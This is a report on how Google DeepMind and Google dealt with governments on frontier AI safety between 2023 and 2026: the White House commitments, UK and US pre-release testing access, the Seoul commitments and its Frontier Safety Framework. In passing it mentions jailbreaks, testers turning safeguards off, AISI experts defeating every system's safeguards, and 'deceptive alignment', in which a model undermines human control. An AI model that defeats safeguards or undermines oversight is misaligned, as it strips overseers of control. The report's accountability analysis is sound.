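# Google DeepMind's dealings with governments and summits on frontier AI, 2023–2025

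## Who acts for Google DeepMind, and the first pledges of 2023

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, based in London. DeepMind began as an independent company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, and put Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, in charge. The laboratory builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The strongest Gemini models are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing models.

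In 2023 hardly any law dealt with frontier models, so governments that wanted to act quickly asked companies for voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. Over the next two years Google and Google DeepMind made such promises in Washington, at AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, and directly to the British government. They also took positions on rules in California and the European Union that would bind them.

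### Which name is on the document

The White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024 list Google as the signatory. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces both lists of signatories. Both "Google" and "Google DeepMind" appear at the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and Google DeepMind answered the British government's questions beforehand in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). The British promises on access for testers are in Google DeepMind's name, as is the later research agreement in the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

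Roughly speaking, Google signs joint company commitments, while Google DeepMind deals with the people who test models. The difference could matter in a dispute. Gemini reaches the public through Google's apps, search engine and cloud service, so a promise from Google plainly covers a product launch, but it is less clear that a promise from Google DeepMind does.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, is in charge of law and policy for the whole company. He represented Google at the White House in July 2023 and announced in 2025 that Google would sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Inside the laboratory, the senior figure is Tom Lue, formerly its general counsel and head of governance. By September 2025, when the law firm Mayer Brown interviewed him for *Leadership in the Law*, Lue was vice-president of frontier AI global affairs. According to Stanford University's profile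 page *Tom Lue*, he oversees the legal, public policy and frontier safety and governance teams, so the staff who negotiate with governments and those who govern safety answer to the same executive. Jennifer Beroshi was head of policy strategy and development in June 2024, when she appeared in Analysys Mason's *Google DeepMind’s vision* (2024). Owen Larter was head of frontier policy and public affairs by June 2026, when he and Frazier discussed how AI companies form their policies in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Larter, 2026).

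Hassabis also speaks on policy directly. In 2026 he proposed a standards body for frontier AI within the US government, which *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* compares to FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But the laboratory remains part of Google, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, makes the final decisions about its structure. He announced a reorganisation of its teams in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

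### The eight White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration published eight promises by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text and groups the promises under safety, security and trust.

On safety, the companies promised to red-team every major public release in scope, using their own staff and independent experts to attack the models deliberately in search of dangerous behaviour. They would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias. The companies choose the experts, and there is no minimum amount of testing. They also promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous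 capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing so. The phrase "work toward" did not oblige Google to give any government a particular piece of information.

On security, the companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. Only staff whose jobs require it should have access, and each company should run a programme to detect insider threats. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, either through new schemes or by adding AI systems to their existing bug bounties.

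The remaining four promises concern trust:

- Mark AI-generated audio and images with a watermark or a record of their origin, and build tools that identify the company's own output. Text is not covered, nor are the default voices of AI assistants.
- Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how they should and should not be used.
- Prioritise research on societal risks. Here the companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children.
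- Build frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer, support training for students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

A scope clause limits these commitments. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of models that a new one would have to beat included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's own PaLM 2, so a Google model that improved on PaLM 2 but fell short of GPT-4 would have been exempt. The meaning of "current" is also unclear. If it means July 2023, every later Gemini flagship is probably covered. If the frontier moves, a model is covered only if it overtakes every rival at its release, and a company in third place has few obligations. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the test to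 a model more powerful than the signatory's own best, as Wang and colleagues point out. That test is much better, but Google had signed the older wording.

The text includes no named auditor, deadline or penalty. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the announcement, noted that some promises involved outside oversight, but nobody had said who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) still described the commitments as a step to take while the White House moved "urgently on regulatory action".

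### One promise in practice: reporting on a new model

If Google releases a new Gemini model that is within scope, it must publish a report under the reporting commitment. The report must cover the safety evaluations Google conducted, the limitations that affect where people should use the model, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of the adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. Under the red-teaming commitment, Google must also disclose its testing procedures in the same report.

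The commitment sets no deadline for the report. The preamble describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, which includes publishing the test results. A critic could reasonably conclude that the report is due by launch day. Google could equally reasonably reply that the operative sentence requires a report for each release but does not require it before the release. The duty also applies only to "new significant model public releases", and the White House defined neither "significant" nor "public release". It is therefore unclear whether a preview open to millions of users counts.

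Readers can check whether a report exists and covers the four topics, but nobody outside the company can see what it omits. Google may withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if it judges that publishing them would be irresponsible. That exception is sensible for the details of a biological weapons test, for example, but Google alone decides how broadly to apply it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

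Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI fulfilled their promise to set up or join a forum by founding the Frontier Model Forum that same month, July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's three stated mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, advance science and independent research, and facilitate information sharing.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit in the American tax category for trade associations. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that it had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations and had a policy against lobbying (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Google DeepMind helps run the Forum through Owen Larter, whom the Ditchley Foundation lists as a board member (*Mr Owen Larter*).

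Information sharing took a while. The Forum had the mandate from the start, but its members signed an agreement only in March 2025, after what the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as a year of work with the firms' experts and lawyers on its scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out what the agreement covers:

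- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also produces short technical papers. In early 2025, it published one on setting thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and another on how to report tests of biological risk.

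The strongest argument for the Forum is that it lets companies share safety information. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, and a rival would not normally hear about it. Competitors must also consider antitrust law when they talk to each other, so a channel their lawyers have approved is useful. An outside writer adds in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that companies might share sensitive safety research with each other that they would never publish.

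The same writer could not judge whether or how the Forum enforces the agreement, because the full text is not public. Standards also raise a different issue from jailbreaks. A threshold is the point at which a company must do something expensive, such as delay a launch, and the companies that would bear the cost are funding the guidance on where to set it. The ban on lobbying is a limited safeguard. Meserole declined to advocate specific measures, but in the same testimony he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels". Those existing channels are voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats sharing with government as optional for developers, on terms that both sides find useful. Meserole's advice may be good, but it is also what the Forum's members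 would want Congress to hear.

### How well Google kept its word

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

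Google scored 76.7% (23 out of 30 points), third behind OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%). The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

| Commitment | Google | Average | Where Google lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 67% | 35% | Covering all the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 75% | 53% | Sharing with government |
| Security of model weights | 33% | 23% | Secure storage; insider threat programme |
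| Outside reporting of flaws | 50% | 34% | Dedicated bounties or prizes |
| Watermarking and provenance | 100% | 92% | None |
| Public reporting | 86% | 64% | Results of adversarial testing |
| Research on societal risks | 100% | 55% | None |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI |

Some of these marks are less informative than they seem. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised publication only in the reporting commitment. Google may well run an insider threat programme without describing it online. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which probably reflects the choice of indicator more than the companies' conduct.

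Google's mark for sharing information with governments looks harsh. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. Yet the commitment refers to governments in general, and the UK AI Security Institute says its work with Google DeepMind goes back to around the end of 2023. The researchers were more lenient about vague promises. They gave credit for constructive steps even where a company also did things that worked against the promise, so Google's full marks on societal risks reflect a low standard.

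The lost point on public reporting matters because the promise was to publish, so a lack of public evidence comes close to a breach. The report lacked adversarial test results, the part that would best help an outsider judge a decision to launch. The scores stop at the end of 2024, before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and the dispute over the model's safety report began.

The published paper also gives inconsistent averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from one company, Palantir, whose score is zero in one place and 100% in another. Google's scores are not affected.

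The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. This is probably because large, early signatories have the staff to write and publish policies, and the same companies join forums. The Forum's influence is a less likely explanation, since Amazon and Meta had been members for only about seven months when the scoring period closed. Membership directly helped companies earn one of the 30 points, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap.

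### What has replaced the pledges in Washington

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody formally withdrew the 2023 commitments. Newer arrangements have since been added to them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early versions of their models to test before release, as reported in GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June Trump signed an order asking AI companies in general for early access. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the final version cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30.

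On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Pichai signed for Google, beside the leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

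- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including a duty to ensure that models do not hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

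Pichai likened these to the financial controls of large corporations (IANS, *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord*, 2026). The comparison is only partly apt, because a listed company's auditor publishes an opinion and a regulator can punish false accounts, whereas the accord has the auditor report to the board and provides no regulator. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

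The companies have now accepted an outside auditor, which the 2023 text most obviously lacked. But none of the four layers requires Google to publish anything, so an outsider trying to repeat Wang and colleagues' exercise on the accord would have little material to work with.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by its board committee. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

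## Giving government testers access to models

The White House commitments let Google choose its own outside testers. The British government wanted to be one of them and had started asking two months earlier. In May 2023 Demis Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street, as Perrigo (2025) recounts in *Ground zero for AI safety*. On 12 June Sunak announced that the three laboratories would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. This would help the government build better evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

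Sunak's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) has one sentence on this promise and no terms. He named no models, so a company could keep the promise by sharing an old one. He also said "early or priority access". Early access presumably means access before the public gets it, but priority access could just mean being first in the queue on launch day. "Access" itself could be anything from an ordinary chat window to a copy of the weights. A week later, TNW's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. They may have agreed more precise terms in private.

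### Google DeepMind's reply to the government

In September 2023 the technology secretary asked Google DeepMind to explain its approach to seven areas of safety. It replied in late October, a few days before the summit at Bletchley Park.

Google DeepMind wrote that it was providing "structured access to one of our leading models" so that people with different perspectives could test it. Structured access means that outsiders use a model through a channel the developer controls, without getting a copy. Google DeepMind also listed structured access "for selected researchers" among its joint projects with the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's new team of AI experts. So by October, the access promised in June covered one unnamed model and was for selected researchers. Google DeepMind did not say whether the public could already use that model.

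The reply gives more detail about evaluations. Teams that build models use evaluations to improve them. Separate internal teams run tests that the builders have not seen, and report to the laboratory's governance bodies. External evaluators widen the range of what is tested. Government testers would belong to this last group and would not be closely involved in the decision to launch. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which consists of Google DeepMind's own senior leaders, recommends whether to go ahead.

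At that point, Google DeepMind's evaluations of its released language models focused on harmful content and fairness. It was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, manipulation and self-replication. It warned against relying on evaluations "as a failsafe". It also said that deciding what score makes a model safe enough is a value judgement, which must be made "in a legitimate way". This is a good argument for involving a government, but Google DeepMind did not draw that conclusion. It offered instead to help policymakers and third parties build their expertise.

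The section on information sharing commits Google DeepMind to very little and does not promise the government any test results. The company agreed that sharing information about capabilities and risks is critical, but called the question of who should receive what an "active discussion". It expected model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, to split into internal and public versions.

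### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the AI companies to discuss testing. Britain, as host, issued a chair's statement summarising what the participants had agreed (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023).

The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that rigorous risk assessment is critical before and after deployment. Developers were responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments recognised a growing role in ensuring external evaluations, and planned to invest in their own testing and share the results with other countries where they safely could. Only Britain had a task with anything like a deadline. Its new AI Safety Institute (AISI), the permanent successor to the taskforce, was to have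 its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

No company committed to handing over any model by any date, and under the statement a bad test result has no consequence for a launch. Governments are to ensure that models "developed within their countries" are evaluated, a qualification that has become more important since. That wording makes the United States responsible for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and leaves Google DeepMind as the only large laboratory on which Britain has a strong claim. Other governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but the statement gives them no right to test anything.

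In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" for governments and companies to jointly test new models before release. He called it "historic" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) and added that companies should not "mark their own homework". Hassabis was more careful in the same press release. He welcomed AISI and called for a collective effort to develop robust tests, but did not offer a model for testing. Most press coverage repeated Sunak's account, though UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

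Sunak may have oversold a vague document, as summit hosts tend to do, or the companies may have told him something that Britain left out of the statement. The second possibility has some support, because he also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had, and the statement mentions no such agreement.

### How outside testing works

Google has used outside testers since the first Gemini model. By Google's account, those who tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024 received a checkpoint, a version of the model saved that February, for "a number of weeks". They could type prompts into a chat interface or use a programming interface (API) to send large numbers of prompts automatically from their own software. They could also turn the safety filters down or off. This was black-box access, meaning the testers could see the model's inputs and outputs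 but not its weights or internal computation.

Filters block dangerous requests and answers, so a tester who wants to know what a model can do needs to remove them. The model will still refuse some requests because of its training. To test it on those requests without searching for jailbreaks, the tester needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

Google chose the groups from universities, civil society and business for their expertise in societal harms, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It paid them for their time, and some worked full-time while others worked one to three days a week. They designed their own methods. Some probed the model by hand and described what they noticed, while others built automated tests and reported numbers. They also met Google's staff regularly to present their work and get suggestions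 about what to examine next. These meetings are probably useful, but testers who take the developer's money and its advice on what to examine are not auditors in the usual sense. Google did not name the groups, so this example shows what it gives outside testers in general, and AISI's terms may have been different.

Arrangements for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 were similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares companies' practices using their published documents and their answers to a survey:

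| Company and model | Deepest access for any outside tester | Longest continuous access | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model | 2–3 weeks | Testers may publish, in most cases after company review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Normal model, filters off | 3–5 weeks | Google DeepMind's staff write internal reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model | Over 5 weeks | Testers may publish after company review |

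Google DeepMind gave its testers more time than OpenAI did, but a less revealing model. It let them send more queries than ordinary customers could, up to a cap, and protected their methods by not logging their prompts. The reporting is the weakest part, because the testers hand over their analyses and raw data and Google DeepMind's own experts then decide how severe the harms are.

UK AISI runs its own tests once it has access to a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI's staff set questions that a computer can mark, longer written tasks such as a laboratory protocol, and agent tasks in which the model has to act over many steps, for example in a simulated computer network. They normally run each task ten times on each model. Experts also try to defeat the safeguards, and have succeeded with every system they have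 tested. AISI mostly reports aggregate results and did not set out to compare developers, so readers cannot use the results to judge how Gemini performed.

In early 2024 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed AISI to clarify how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. Nobody had set a procedure, and no policy stopped a company from releasing a model that AISI considered risky. The same report said that AISI had access to Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, before its release.

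### Was Google DeepMind the only one?

In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory to have given AISI access before deployment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models in advance, and Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without letting AISI test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Others in the industry worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to launches. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed the story in its newsletter and concluded that companies will not keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

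Readers objected that nobody could point to the commitment. One suspected it was only the Bletchley session on testing, which was "devoid of specific commitments". Another thought there was probably a handshake agreement and that the companies had violated its spirit, because none of them had disputed its existence when they had the chance. The newsletter's writers then revised their opening to describe the evidence more carefully.

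The claim that Google DeepMind was alone is also uncertain. One commentator said people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had privately told them that other laboratories were sharing unreleased models too. That is hearsay, although Politico's sources were also anonymous. UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, is the best public evidence. In it, AISI's chair wrote that the institute had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed" and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing. The mention of a single model fits Politico's story, and that model may well have been Gemini Ultra. "Real engagement" could mean either access or meetings.

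I agree with Politico that Google DeepMind was probably ahead of its rivals in early 2024. But the accusation that the others broke a promise is much weaker, because the published text did not require them to share anything. For the same reason, Google DeepMind deserves credit for doing more than it had promised in writing at Bletchley. It did not always do so, since AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did.

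### Gemini 3

Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) states that the company "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained independent assessments from the firms Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google also withheld Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, from subscribers for some weeks to allow extra safety testing. The post does not specify how long AISI had access or what it found.

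Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes some results from unnamed outside testers. On chemical and biological weapons, the testers found that the model might save time for people with technical training, but was of minimal use to people with less training and sometimes hindered them. They rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google found these results consistent with its own and considered them when it decided that the model had not reached any of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

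The outside testers examined an earlier version of the model. Google then compared it with the final version and judged that the final one was not materially more capable. A shortcut like this is hard to avoid when testing takes weeks and development continues, but it means that Google's own comparison determines whether the outside results apply to the final model. The testers' full reports are not public, so readers cannot check whether the testers would summarise their findings as Google did.

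Google's reports still cover outside testing. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The company's standing rules are looser, as its *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate".

In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked the British government whether AISI had received the same access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as it had to Gemini 3. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Narayan (2026), declined to give "a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could use, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where possible.

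There are decent reasons for this secrecy, since competitors would value knowing that an unreleased model exists. But it also lets a company publicise the access it has given without disclosing when it has given none, and the government that received the promise won't comment in either case.

### The agreements of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Google DeepMind and the UK government announced two agreements. Hassabis and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, signed the broader one, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which lasts 36 months. Under it, Google DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", and the two will exchange information about what frontier models can do, signs that progress is accelerating, economic effects and new security risks.

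This wording drops "early" from Sunak's "early or priority access". It adds "technical", which suggests something better than a customer account, and "frontier models" at least identifies a category. But the promise is less firm than one might have expected after two and a half years of practice. The section on AISI does not mention testing before release, and the whole memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding.

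The party that the memorandum calls "Google DeepMind" is legally Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, so the promise is Google's as well as the laboratory's.

Most of the memorandum concerns other things. Google is to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments and seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. British scientists get priority access to Google's scientific tools. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described the partnership as centred on access for science and education. The department that signed for Britain is also responsible for AISI, so it wants Google's help with public services and has to test Google's models. The memorandum gives Google no advantage in procurement, which should reassure its competitors, but it would still be awkward for the department to publish an unwelcome test result about a partner.

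The second agreement covers research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list shared access to Google DeepMind's models, data and ideas, as well as joint publications. The first topics are:

- monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer;
- models that follow instructions correctly but harm their users' wellbeing;
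- the effects of AI on work and the economy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions only the first and third of these, and refers to shared data and ideas but not models. The omission may be loose drafting. Either way, research access differs from safety testing before launch, because researchers can learn a lot about chains of thought from a model that has been public for months. Joint publication is the main addition, since AISI's safety tests of Gemini have mostly stayed private.

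Isaac and Larter also write that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". This is compatible with AISI receiving Gemini 2.5 Pro late, because they do not claim that every test took place before release.

### Testing in the United States

Google was much slower to reach an agreement with American testers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive access to their major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* from NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the institute. Neowin's *The US AI Safety Institute will have early access to new models* called Google "notably absent".

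Google DeepMind's agreement came on 5 May 2026, together with Microsoft's and xAI's, after the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements as building on "previously announced partnerships", which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google may have shared models informally before then, but its first announced agreement appears to have come some 20 months after those of its two main rivals. This is roughly the reverse of what Politico had reported in Britain, perhaps because each laboratory began with the government closest to home.

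The American arrangement looks deeper in some respects. CAISI tests models before and after release, and developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, although NIST did not specify whether Google does. Staff from across government can take part, and testing can take place in classified settings, which matters when a test involves secret knowledge about weapons. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST did not announce a minimum testing period or any power to delay a launch.

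The American and British arrangements can conflict. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, though it gave comparable American organisations access, according to the *Financial Times* report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American laboratories were turning protectionist. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official who explained to Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

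Neither report concerned Google. But Google is also an American company, and the British memorandum would not require Google to refuse if the White House made the same request about Gemini.

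## The Seoul commitments and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley, Google and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. They promised to limit the risks they would take with frontier models and to be open about how they did so. Ten months later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking these commitments.

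### What the companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first outcome, managing risk, takes up five of them:

- **I.** Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including any by their home governments.
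- **II.** Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and monitor how close each model comes.
- **III.** Explain how the company will keep risks below those thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights.
- **IV.** Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. If nothing can bring the risk down, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
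- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all of this.

Paragraph IV is much stronger than anything in the White House commitments, which did not oblige Google to withhold a model. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

The second outcome, accountability, consists of paragraph VI, under which companies assign staff and resources to keeping the first five promises. The third is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies "provide public transparency on the implementation of" paragraphs I to VI. They may withhold information if publishing it would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but they should still share it with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", governments and other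 external actors help assess their models' risks, the adequacy of their safety framework and their adherence to it.

The exceptions in paragraph VII apply only to paragraphs I to VI, so on a strict reading commercial secrecy does not excuse a company from explaining who tests its models. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States.

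The companies also affirmed a list of best practices that closely follows the White House commitments. One is to "publicly report" what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them. These practices have no deadline. The document sets one only for the safety framework, a company's rules on dangerous capabilities, which each signatory was to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

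### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind met the deadline early, publishing its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies announced the commitments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* asked companies to publish frameworks by the Paris summit "unless they have already done so", so this first version was arguably enough. Google DeepMind nevertheless revised it on 4 February 2025, shortly before Paris. Other signatories did worse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists policies from only ten of the 16 original signatories.

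The framework centres on "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities at which a model without safeguards would pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, sets levels for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with cyberattacks; acceleration of AI research; and deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control.

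Staff regularly test the strongest models and compare the results with an alert threshold, set below the critical level as a safety margin. If a model reaches the alert threshold, they analyse the risk and draw up a response plan for approval by one or more of Google's internal councils. If it reaches the critical level, they must write a safety case, an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk far enough, and an internal body must accept it before the model's general release.

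This is a reasonable answer to the first three paragraphs of the Seoul commitments, but Google DeepMind's answer to paragraph IV has changed over time. In the first version of its framework, the company wrote that it "would put on hold" development or deployment if safeguards were not ready, or add other protocols to keep the model from reaching a critical level unprotected. Under the second version, a response plan "may involve" a hold. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, published on 22 September 2025, is firmer about release. It bars the company from releasing a model at a critical level for misuse to anyone outside the company until an internal body has accepted the model's safety case.

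But version 3.0 also lets that body consider what rival models can do. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk and is easier to approve. This is a sensible way to estimate the harm done by one more release, but it is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which requires the remaining risk to stay below a threshold the company set beforehand, whatever its rivals do.

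The framework is narrower than paragraph VII on sharing information with governments. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A model that has only reached an alert threshold doesn't qualify. In 2024 the laboratory was still exploring how to involve outside testers, and version 2.0 says only that the laboratory "may use" them where it needs their expertise.

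Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, dated 17 April 2026, adds a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels for significant but not severe harm, and requires stronger protection of model weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called it an improvement overall, but found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement.

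### One threshold, from test to response

Under version 2.0, for example, a model reached the level called Cyber Uplift 1 if it could help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more, compared with using 2024 AI tools.

To test for this, Google DeepMind took about 50 hacking challenges from an outside supplier and sorted them by the skills a real attack requires: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The easy challenges are at a college student's level and the hard ones at an experienced professional's. The updated version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the March release solved six of eight easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and four of 12 hard ones.

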